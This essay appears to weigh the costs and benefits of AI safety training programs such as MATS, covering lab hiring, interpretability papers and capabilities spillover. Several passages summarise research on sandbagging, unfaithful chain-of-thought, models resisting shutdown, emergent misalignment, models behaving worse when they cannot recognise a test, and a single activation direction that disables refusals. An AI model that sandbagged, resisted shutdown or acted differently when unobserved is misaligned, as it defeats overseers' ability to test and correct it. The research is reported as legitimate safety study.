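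Kidd calls this emphasis "acceleration over conversion", where conversion means bringing in someone who would otherwise have worked on something else. He prefers to speed up people who are already strong because researchers take a long time to train and many drop out. Much of the knowledge is also hard to write down, so newcomers have to learn it from a few experienced mentors. If mentors' time is scarce, it makes sense to spend it on the people who will do the most with it.

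The earlier formula, *d* × (*a* − *r*), shows how this could work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's replacement hire would do work worth 8 units a year. Getting a researcher six months earlier gains the lab 6 units if that researcher's work is worth 20 units a year. Converting someone who then stays for five years gains it only 5 units if their work is worth 9 units a year. Kidd's approach therefore depends on the best researchers being much better than the people a lab could otherwise hire.

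Kidd argues that his fellows don't have better options. MATS pays less than a full-time job and carries less prestige than an offer from an established safety organisation, so someone with such an offer would presumably take it. MATS accepts only about 15% of applicants, and he says many of those it rejects are very capable but can't find anything better. He expects that without programs like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

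This is a reasonable argument that most fellows couldn't have gone straight into a good research job, but it doesn't establish how long they would have had to wait for one. A determined researcher with a grant might have needed three extra months or three extra years, and the program is far more valuable if it saved them years. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that with truly exceptional people, MATS's main job is to "get out of their way". MATS may therefore do the least to speed up the people whose time is most valuable.

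MATS can still make strong people easier to hire. Kidd reports that hiring managers have money and vacancies but find few candidates who meet their standard. Fast-growing teams also need people who can soon manage others. He believed that one manager in Anthropic's alignment science group had 18 people reporting to them. A scholar with a paper and a reference from a respected mentor might be hired sooner than an equally good researcher unknown to the team.

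### Alumni who work elsewhere

Most people who go through these programs never join Anthropic or Google DeepMind. By Nanda's count, 43 of his 50 trainees were not doing interpretability at any frontier lab. If the only benefit of training were influence inside labs, a funder would be paying to train about seven people for each one who had that influence.

But researchers can use their training outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to MATS, Joseph Bloom's team at the UK AI Security Institute recently published research on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Bloom can't put a technique into Gemini himself, but a government institute can study models from several companies and doesn't have to sell any of them.

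Alumni also start organisations. MATS says 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives in all. Apollo Research is the example most relevant to interpretability. One respondent to the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them see each other's work before committing.

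Jesse Hoogland co-founded Timaeus to study how models develop during training. He thinks something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without Timaeus, but that the group probably brought it forward by more than a year.

Apollo later led the 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, so a program that trained some of Apollo's founders also contributed indirectly to one of the field's main reference works. A funder who counted only lab hires would miss both Apollo and the review. A funder who cares about safety research in general would count much of the other 43 scholars' work, and critics who think moving researchers into labs is harmful might value that work more than the work of the seven.

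## The case that published results are the main return

A researcher who joins Google DeepMind works for one lab, but researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, universities and government institutes can all read a paper as soon as it goes online, even if their employers hire none of the people who wrote it. Someone who sees publications as the main return thinks this reach is worth more than the later work of the few people who get lab jobs.

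A good method helps a lab no matter whom it hires, so a paper's value doesn't depend on who the lab would otherwise have hired.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from David Bau's group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome. Later researchers found that if they mentioned the Eiffel Tower before asking where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome" again. The edit had apparently added a very strong new association without removing the old one. Nanda still thinks the paper was good, but anyone hoping to delete dangerous knowledge from a model needs to know whether an edit removes it or only adds to it. Outsiders could hardly have found the problem if the group had kept its method private.

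Comparing the date of an outside paper with that of a lab's own version gives a rough estimate of how much time the outside paper saved the lab. This works only if the two groups worked independently. The estimate is too low if the lab built on the outside paper, since its own version might otherwise have come much later, and too high if the lab already had the result and was slow to write it up. It helps to check whether the lab's paper cites the outside one, and for what.

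### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those directions from two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

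Their autoencoder takes a vector of activations **x**, turns it into a longer list of feature strengths **c**, and rebuilds an approximation **x̂** from the features. They trained it to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them.

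To test whether the features were readable, the researchers had a language model look at text that activated a feature and describe what the feature responded to. The language model then used its description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the feature by how well the predictions correlated with its real activity. A feature for the letter W scored 0.55, and one described as covering actions by a subject or object scored −0.11. On average, the features scored higher than neurons and older statistical methods in the early layers, but the advantage shrank deeper in the model and had almost disappeared by the last layer. In one case study, removing a feature for apostrophes made the model less likely to write the "s" that usually comes next.

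Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, followed on 5 October. Judging by the dates alone, the outside paper saved the field five weeks at most.

The dates of the final papers probably understate what outsiders contributed. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had already posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders for this purpose, and Cunningham's group built on it. Anthropic's researchers cited both groups' work and credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when their own team was trying them as one of several approaches. They also said that their 2022 paper on superposition had motivated the outside project. Ideas had therefore gone from Anthropic to the outside researchers, and perhaps back, before either final paper came out.

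Anthropic's evidence was stronger in several ways. It trained on 8 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 800 times as many as Cunningham's group used. It also repeated the analysis on a model with scrambled parameters to check that the features didn't simply reflect patterns in the text. This fits the objection made to the Long-Term Future Fund that only Anthropic's paper gave others enough to build on.

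But Anthropic had studied a model with a single layer, and a sceptic could have doubted that the method would work on more realistic models. Using the same basic technique, Cunningham's group had independently found readable features in the two Pythia models, which have 6 and 24 layers. This replication made Anthropic's result more believable, a benefit that comparing dates leaves out.

### Transcoders in 2024

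A sparse autoencoder helps a researcher see what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. Much of the computation happens in blocks of neurons called MLPs, and tracing a feature through one can involve thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced each block with a transcoder, a wider network that receives the same input and learns to imitate the block's output while using only a few features at a time.

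The replacement makes it simple to calculate how much feature *i* in one layer contributes to feature *j* in a later one, leaving aside effects that pass through the model's attention mechanism:

$$\text{contribution} = z_i(\mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec},i} \cdot \mathbf{f}_{\text{enc},j})$$

Here *z* is how active the earlier feature is on a particular text. The bracketed part compares what the earlier feature writes with what the later one reads. It depends only on the transcoders' parameters, so it is the same for every text. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, a researcher can use the bracketed part to check whether English surnames would activate it too, without finding sentences that contain them.

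In one test of their method, the researchers shuffled 50 transcoder features together with 50 sparse autoencoder features and, without knowing which kind each one was, judged whether they could interpret it. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. In another test, they tried to work out what some features did without reading any text that activated them. They traced one feature back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the text, they found that they were right.

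The paper appeared in June 2024. On 27 March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's method for drawing a graph of the steps a model takes towards an answer. It describes the core logic of the graphs as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Anthropic's version uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The team also developed better ways to prune the graphs and an interactive display for exploring them.

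Anthropic's researchers then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million features. The largest model in the outside paper had 1.4 billion parameters, and no outsider could have tried the method on Claude without access to its internals. This is the clearest case of a lab adopting an outside result, and Anthropic didn't need to hire Dunefsky or Chlenski to do it. But it had hired Gurnee and Cunningham, who both had outside experience and co-wrote its paper.

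The outside paper probably gained less than nine months. Anthropic researchers had already proposed the idea under another name, though they hadn't explored it in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson, the corresponding author of the Anthropic paper, for a discussion that inspired them to investigate transcoders. Anthropic also credits Ge and colleagues, who had used transcoders to draw similar graphs. Without Dunefsky's paper, Anthropic could have learned much of the same from Ge's.

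On the other hand, Anthropic had the idea but published a full study of it only after others had shown that it worked. Without that demonstration, the team might have spent the time on something else. A gain of a few months to a year seems plausible.

Other people could use both papers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's method, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced free software for drawing the graphs and ready-made cross-layer transcoders for small open models. Anthropic estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on a single high-end chip, which a university group could afford. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the estimate is 3,844 hours. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoders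 to biology, in models trained on data from individual cells, a use that funders of AI safety research probably didn't have in mind.

Publication also exposed Anthropic's version to criticism. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, built a toy model whose workings were already known. It found that a cross-layer transcoder could describe a computation with many steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model had produced it. It also found early signs that, in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders can give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. The weakness comes from Anthropic's extension, so the simpler outside version may be the safer choice for some questions.

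### Refusal, reasoning and emergent misalignment

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that a model's refusal of harmful requests depended on a single direction in its activations. Companies train models extensively to refuse such requests, so it was surprising and rather worrying that refusal was so simple and easy to disrupt.

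Nanda, who supervised the work, says it inspired projects at several frontier labs, including a Meta paper on fixing the weakness. If so, it fits the case for publication well. The finding was relevant to every company that releases open models, and those companies could respond without hiring anyone. However, two of the authors, Nina Panickssery and Wes Gurnee, have since worked at Anthropic.

The time gained is hard to estimate because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published the same finding later. The gain could be years, but the method is simple and the models are public, so another outside group might well have found the same thing within months.

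Some of the more recent work by Nanda's scholars and collaborators concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy led a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Their team asked models which of two quantities was greater, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers and wrote plausible reasoning for each, choosing facts to fit each answer and never mentioning the order. Nanda doesn't think this makes the reasoning useless to read. He told Wiblin it matters more whether a model could carry out something like sabotage without revealing it in its chain of thought, which is much harder.

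In the same interview, Nanda described a Google DeepMind project on models that resisted being shut down. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' reasoning and suspected that they were just confused, and clearer instructions ended the resistance. Nanda said people outside a big lab could easily have done this work on an open model: "This didn't need to be us who did this." That is encouraging for a program that wants to produce useful papers, but it also means that many other people could produce the same ones.

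Several scholars have worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it express extremist views on unrelated subjects. They helped explain why this happens, and one project used interpretability to prevent it without changing the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a follow-up by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, makes the claim in its title. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists it at ICLR 2026, a leading conference. It's too early to tell what the labs will do with it.

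Sometimes the lab publishes first. At the same conference, Tim Tian Hua and colleagues presented a paper on steering models to behave as they would in normal use even when they recognise a test. Anthropic had already reported doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later outside paper can still be valuable if it lets other people study the method on models whose internals they can access, but it doesn't make the original finding happen sooner.

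### Shared tools

TransformerLens lets researchers read and change the activations of many open models without writing the code for each one. SAELens does a similar job for training sparse autoencoders. Neither has an obvious lab equivalent whose release date could be compared with its own. A lab that builds tools for its own models has little reason to release the tools, and outsiders might not be able to run them anyway.

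A better measure for a tool is the work it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers each avoid two weeks of programming because a library exists. That saves 400 weeks, or about eight years of one person's time, and one or two people might have built the library in a year. If someone else would have written a similar library a few months later, the gain would be smaller, but still large for a single project.

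In the transcoder paper, Dunefsky and colleagues thanked Joseph Bloom for advice on using and extending SAELens, which he had released a few months earlier. The Long-Term Future Fund had already supported Bloom and also funded Dunefsky, so one of its grantees may have saved another some time.

Labs use outside tools too. To show readers that sparse autoencoders have problems, Google DeepMind's team suggested typing any sentence into Neuronpedia and looking at the features that activate, many of which don't match a clear explanation. The team also pointed to SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues created it with several co-authors from Google DeepMind.

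### Google DeepMind's change of direction

A serious objection to counting papers is that many improved a method that one of the two labs soon valued much less. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying how they work. By March 2025 it had decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a low priority.

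Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision by describing a test of whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to detect users who wanted a model's help to cause harm. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds, including tricks the detectors hadn't seen. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt.

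A detector that used one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless prompts had different formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have learned to detect instead of harmful intent.

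They said these results alone would not have been enough to change their plans. They also relied on negative findings from three other groups about probing, making models forget information, and steering model behaviour. One group's findings appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a project from Nanda's MATS stream. Its first version is dated 23 February 2025, about a month before the lab announced its decision.

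This is good evidence that published results can change what a lab works on. It is also the best reply to the objection, because a paper that persuades people to stop using a disappointing method can be as useful as one that introduces a good method. If a negative result saved 20 researchers six months each, again with invented numbers, it would free ten researcher-years for other work.

The same pair of lead researchers had been more hopeful a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that their results had become substantially more negative since a previous post, and that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods even in difficult conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods could do several tasks where sparse autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. A program that judged its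 scholars only by positive results would have discouraged them from checking their work this carefully.

Researchers have continued to publish negative results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML paper, used artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although those autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. Much earlier research had used reconstruction as a measure of progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve mediocre measures of this kind.

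But outside programs deserve only part of the credit for the saving, because they had also helped to make sparse autoencoders popular. Nanda and his co-authors had ten papers at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2025, according to ML Anthology, and six had sparse autoencoders or crosscoders (a close relative) in the title. None of their five papers at ICLR 2026 did. Part of the value of the negative results therefore came from ending work that the same mentor's program had encouraged. A funder estimating the programs' net benefit should subtract the effort that the earlier enthusiasm misdirected.

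Some of the earlier papers were still useful, too. Nanda said in his talk that sparse autoencoders are still very good for suggesting explanations that a researcher hadn't thought of. They do worse than simpler tools when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Smith and colleagues also singled out Matryoshka autoencoders, an improvement by Bart Bussmann and other outside researchers working with Nanda, as a sign that some of the method's faults could be fixed.

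The two labs also reached different conclusions from much the same research. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote that sparse autoencoders and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform the field any time soon. In the same month, Anthropic published its most ambitious work on transcoders. Academic interest has continued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, still cites the Cunningham and Dunefsky papers, along with recent attempts to use sparse autoencoders for search engines, image models and many other things. The value of the outside papers depends partly on which lab turns out to be right.

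In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team called on people in industry and academia to adopt its new approach and to design new methods only after simple ones, such as asking the model, have failed. By this standard, many papers that introduced elaborate methods should first have shown that simple ones weren't good enough.

Some critics think the standard itself is a mistake. One commenter on the team's post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability must always beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. If these critics are right, a funder who drops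 every project without a practical result after a year or two will lose some of the best ones.

### Lab employees as supervisors

Most of these papers were not purely outside work. Nanda supervised the refusal and transcoder papers and the negative result on probing while he was at Google DeepMind. Three of his five papers at ICLR 2026 had another co-author who had worked on the lab's study of sparse autoencoders. The main exception is the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which lists affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. It also had the shortest lag.

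Publication added much less for a lab whose staff were involved in the research. Rajamanoharan co-wrote the outside paper on probing and co-led Google DeepMind's own experiment, so his team would have known the outside result even if nobody had published it. The lab's decision therefore shows that the research mattered, but is weaker evidence that publishing it did. Despite Batson's early conversation, Anthropic's researchers had no such access to the details of the transcoder project and probably learned most of them from the paper.

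Lab supervisors also affect which papers get written. A scholar who hopes to impress a mentor will tend to choose the mentor's favourite subject, which for much of 2024 was sparse autoencoders. Scholars may then repeat a lab's mistakes instead of exploring ideas the lab has overlooked. But a supervisor who knows the lab's problems can steer scholars away from questions that nobody there needs answered and tell them what Anthropic or Google DeepMind has already tried.

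## The case that moving researchers into labs does harm

Some critics think Anthropic and Google DeepMind are building something very dangerous, and that a program that trains researchers for them may do more harm than good. By contrast, people who disagree about whether papers or researchers matter more usually agree that a good interpretability hire at either company does some good.

Some of the critics' objections imply that a placement does less good than it seemed to, while others imply that it does more harm than good. A funder who decides that a placement is half as valuable as it looked should pay half as much for it, but one who decides that it does net harm should pay nothing.

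A program that fills a harmful lab job does not necessarily do harm. In the earlier formula, *d* × (*a* − *r*), both *a* and *r* can be negative. Suppose an alumnus takes a job that does 10 units of harm a year. If the replacement would also have done 10, the program has changed nothing. If the replacement would have been more careless and done 12, the placement is a gain of 2 units a year.

### Interpretability as training for other jobs

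Someone who spends a year on interpretability learns to run large models, write efficient code for them and work out why an experiment failed. AI companies pay very well for the same skills because they need them for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. A scholar can therefore leave a safety program well prepared for a capabilities job, whatever they intended when they applied.

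*A Rocket-Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that interpretability has come to dominate AI safety partly because it is useful to companies for reasons other than safety. It compares interpretability to NASA's rocket work in the 1960s, which overlapped with the military's missile program.

In the comments, one reader argued that the main commercial benefit of interpretability was staff. The reader said that interpretability trains people for ordinary machine learning jobs better than any other kind of alignment research, and was confident that many young researchers choose it partly for that reason. According to the reader, Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor MATS streams and junior posts in interpretability because they know how to judge the work and think these hires are more likely to move to capabilities later.

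Another reader thought it likely that some people take up interpretability to build skills for a well-paid job, but said this was very different from a claim about the labs' motives. This reader was "pretty skeptical" that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's MATS stream to hire for capabilities, and didn't think the company funded it directly, but found the motive more plausible for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. The first reader conceded that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom, but still expected Google DeepMind to be much less keen on its staff mentoring people if the results didn't impress machine learning researchers.

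Both were guessing about what managers think, which matters less to a funder than where the alumni end up working. Whatever a lab's reasons for sponsoring a stream, the alumni might all become safety researchers, or half of them might move to product teams.

The research itself might also speed up capabilities. One commenter didn't think interpretability had made a major contribution to them yet. Another would have bet that it had, because Chris Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks. They compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely helps machine learning research though nobody can name an advance it caused. The first commenter thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere, but expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved. If so, published papers would do at least as much of the damage as lab hires,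 since every company can read them, and a funder with this worry would have no reason to prefer producing papers to training researchers for labs.

In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023) answered the charge that his program supplied capabilities staff. He believed that most scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to deter people who just wanted a career in AI by advertising mainly through AI safety channels, expecting applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk, and paying much less than an industry internship. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part for no stipend, so money probably wasn't what attracted them.

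If Kidd is right, most alumni in capabilities jobs would have had similar jobs without MATS, and some of those in safety jobs would otherwise have been working on capabilities. But one survey respondent wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better.

### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

The most recent figure on where alumni go comes from the comments on a post by Asya Bergal, who funds training programs at Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) argued that more people should work on recruiting and training others for AI safety. A reader asked how many people such efforts send into capabilities work. Someone who referred to MATS alumni as "our alumni" replied that eight work in safety for every one in capabilities. This is the program's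 own claim, and the commenter didn't explain how MATS classified the jobs.

If about 335 alumni work in safety, as estimated earlier, the ratio implies that roughly 42 work in capabilities, or about five for each of the eight cohorts before 2026. In 2023 MATS said that even one to five per cohort seemed "very unlikely", although its later cohorts were larger.

The ratio is also much less favorable than the one from the 2024 alumni survey. Of that survey's 72 respondents, 78% were doing alignment research and only one reported working on capabilities, a ratio of about 56 to 1. Including two late respondents who also worked on capabilities lowers it to roughly 19 to 1. Only 46% of alumni responded, and those who had left safety may have been less inclined to answer a safety program's survey. Others may have changed jobs since.

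The categories are also blurred. One of the three was clearly doing capabilities work, since they said they were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. But another described their job as "AI safety-boosting startups", and some alumni on lab safety teams ticked both boxes.

The alumni include eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher. If each safety researcher does one unit of good, the group does net harm only if each capabilities researcher does more than eight units of harm. In 2023 Kidd thought one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy problems left. That implies each capabilities researcher does 0.1 to 0.2 units of harm. The 2026 commenter guessed that one new safety researcher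 could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they thought 10 "isn't crazy".

Another reader used made-up numbers to reach a similar conclusion. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a program that adds 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. This is reassuring only if the ratio is what matters, because if the total amount of capabilities research determines how soon dangerous systems arrive, the 500 extra capabilities researchers still bring that date closer.

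The numbers also depend on what counts as safety. A method that makes today's chatbots more reliable may help a company sell them and build the next model sooner, but fail on a system far smarter than people. One commenter worried that much alignment research fits this description and could do more harm than good. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of the claim, but knew people who did.

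This objection can make the program's value negative. Let *k* be the number of the eight safety researchers whose work really speeds up capabilities, and *h* the units of harm that each capabilities researcher does. The nine alumni do harm overall if

$$8 - k < h \times (1 + k)$$

If *h* is 1, it's enough for four of the eight to do harm. If *h* is 0.2, the less favourable end of Kidd's 2023 range, it takes seven. A critic therefore has to believe that capabilities researchers do far more damage than Kidd estimates, that nearly all the supposed safety work does harm, or some combination of the two.

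Labs are also growing so fast that MATS can supply only a small share of their hires. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says frontier AI companies have been growing two- or threefold each year. A company that doubles in a year has to hire as many people as it already employs, so 42 alumni spread over several years would make little difference. This limits how much harm the program can do through these hires, but doesn't make them beneficial.

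One commenter on Bergal's post made a much broader accusation. They wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to get people working on AI risk, and that anyone who counts those companies among the results should probably conclude that the efforts have been strongly harmful so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of people worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which others now draw on when deciding what to do about AI.

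Bergal found the accusation unpersuasive for similar reasons. She thinks the world would otherwise face the same risks more blindly and with less time to prepare. She also expects programs to speed up AI much less from now on, because so much money and interest come from elsewhere. Habryka was less confident, and considered it "pretty plausible" that the total effect so far was strongly negative.

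He suggested a rough test based on where a program sends people. Bad programs mostly send them to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while good ones put them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. A program that existed to fill posts at Anthropic would probably fail this test. Nanda's stream is harder to judge because most of its scholars haven't joined a lab's interpretability team.

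### Fewer researchers outside the labs

When a lab hires an outside researcher, it removes someone who could have checked its claims independently. The critique of Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders was only a one-week project, but it needed people who understood the method well and could publish without Anthropic's permission. If Anthropic had hired them first, they might have found the same flaw, but the company would have decided whether to make it public.

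Outside organisations have lost good people to the labs. Engels left his PhD early for Google DeepMind, and Chughtai went from Apollo Research to work with the same team. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, left to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He doesn't do interpretability, but a funder that loses one of its main thinkers on AI risk may become worse at judging the labs' claims. People also move the other way. Cammarata did his early work on neurons at OpenAI and now publishes from Goodfire. A few well-known cases can't show whether more people move into labs or out of them, or how much of the movement in either direction is connected to training programs.

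Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may be taking too much of the AI safety community's talent. He mentions groupthink, reluctance to criticise Anthropic and the danger of depending too heavily on one organisation, and says that people might do more good if they were spread more widely. He thinks safety researchers should carefully compare a job at Anthropic with jobs at nonprofits, governments and other companies. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thought it was a much better place for his particular project, and he admits that he is making the concentration worse.

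One commenter on Bergal's post predicted that recent recruitment efforts wouldn't produce many new lab employees, and called this "a plus not a minus". Bergal thinks many of the people Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could do more good by founding a training organisation or joining one early. But she says the same of new hires at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, so she isn't arguing that outside research is better than lab research.

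The main reply is that training programs also supply the outside organisations. Of Nanda's first 50 scholars, 43 weren't doing interpretability at a frontier lab. If all 43 stayed in outside research, which is a generous assumption, the program reduced the number of outside researchers only if more than 43 of the 50 would have been doing such research without it. While recruiting for its ninth cohort, MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked at organisations including METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the big labs.

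The number of researchers who join labs probably understates the loss, since the labs can choose the strongest people. Seven excellent researchers might have caught more mistakes than 20 average ones. But if a scholar hadn't applied, the lab might have hired a different outside researcher, which would still have left one fewer outside the labs.

This objection usually shows that an individual placement is less valuable, not that it is harmful. Suppose a researcher would do work worth 10 units a year at a lab and 8 outside. Moving them adds 2 units, not 10. The move does harm only if they would have been more useful outside, which is most likely for someone with a rare ability to test a lab's claims and least likely for someone who would have spent the year looking for funding.

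### What employees study, publish and say

A researcher who joins a lab gets a manager, a large salary and often shares in the company, any of which could change their work. A commenter on the rocket post described how this happens to people who care about extreme risks. Some knowingly choose projects that will end up in a product or get more support for being useful. Others drift towards such projects because the company backs them, or because they come to overestimate how much the work helps with safety. The commenter was sympathetic to the view that a high fraction of safety work at AI companies has a negligible effect on the risk of AI takeover.

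The same commenter doubted that interpretability gets much more funding for being commercially useful. They also guessed that fewer than half of the lab staff whose stated aim is to prevent an AI takeover are funded because of a direct commercial case. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave scientific reasons for its turn to practical results and published the disappointing experiments. Commercial pressure isn't needed to explain the change, but the company may still have steered its researchers toward it.

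Labs publish some results that embarrass them, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less able to recognise a test. But outsiders see only what a company chooses to release, so they can't tell how many such results, if any, go unpublished.

Carlsmith negotiated with Anthropic over these dangers before he joined. They agreed that he would need the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects some friction, because colleagues can put informal pressure on him, readers may treat his opinions differently now that he works for an AI company, and he will be busier. He says that if he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat it as a strong reason to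 leave.

He also worries that his opinions might change for bad reasons. He had already published many of his main views on AI, so anyone can compare them with what he says later, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. But he won't promise never to come to agree with his colleagues, since they might be right. He intends to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value.

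Carlsmith thinks the technology the company is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and because he wanted to see from the inside what he had been writing about.

He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm overall, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He thinks a leading AI company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as setting a good example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He also thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm, as long as their own work helps. A funder can apply the same reasoning to a placement. Even someone convinced that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous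 has to ask what this particular researcher will change.

A researcher who joins a lab might change its reputation. A commenter on the rocket post offered the "more cynical hypothesis" that labs invest in safety partly to attract talent and look responsible to regulators. If a respected researcher's arrival persuades officials to trust a company more than they should, the move could do harm even if the research is excellent. Carlsmith publicly listed his disagreements with Anthropic, partly so that nobody would mistake his joining for full approval.

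Most program alumni can't protect themselves as well as he did. He had written about AI for years, already had a good job, and could risk making demands. A 27-year-old who joins a lab straight from MATS has probably published a paper or two about activations but nothing about whether the company should exist. If their views change over the next few years, it will be hard for anyone, including them, to tell whether the evidence or the job changed their mind.

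## Would the researchers have reached lab teams anyway?

A program is responsible for the good or harm a lab placement does only if the researcher wouldn't have got there without the program. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs for evidence on this and found that none had published a comparison group. The programs included MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. She used AI to search for their published results, then checked every figure against the live page.

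None of the 17 programs had published a follow-up of its rejected applicants or said before a cohort started which outcomes it would measure. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. By her count, they and similar programs had received at least $70 million.

Some of the headline figures are hard to interpret. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, which runs a research program, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found that figure only in recruitment posts.

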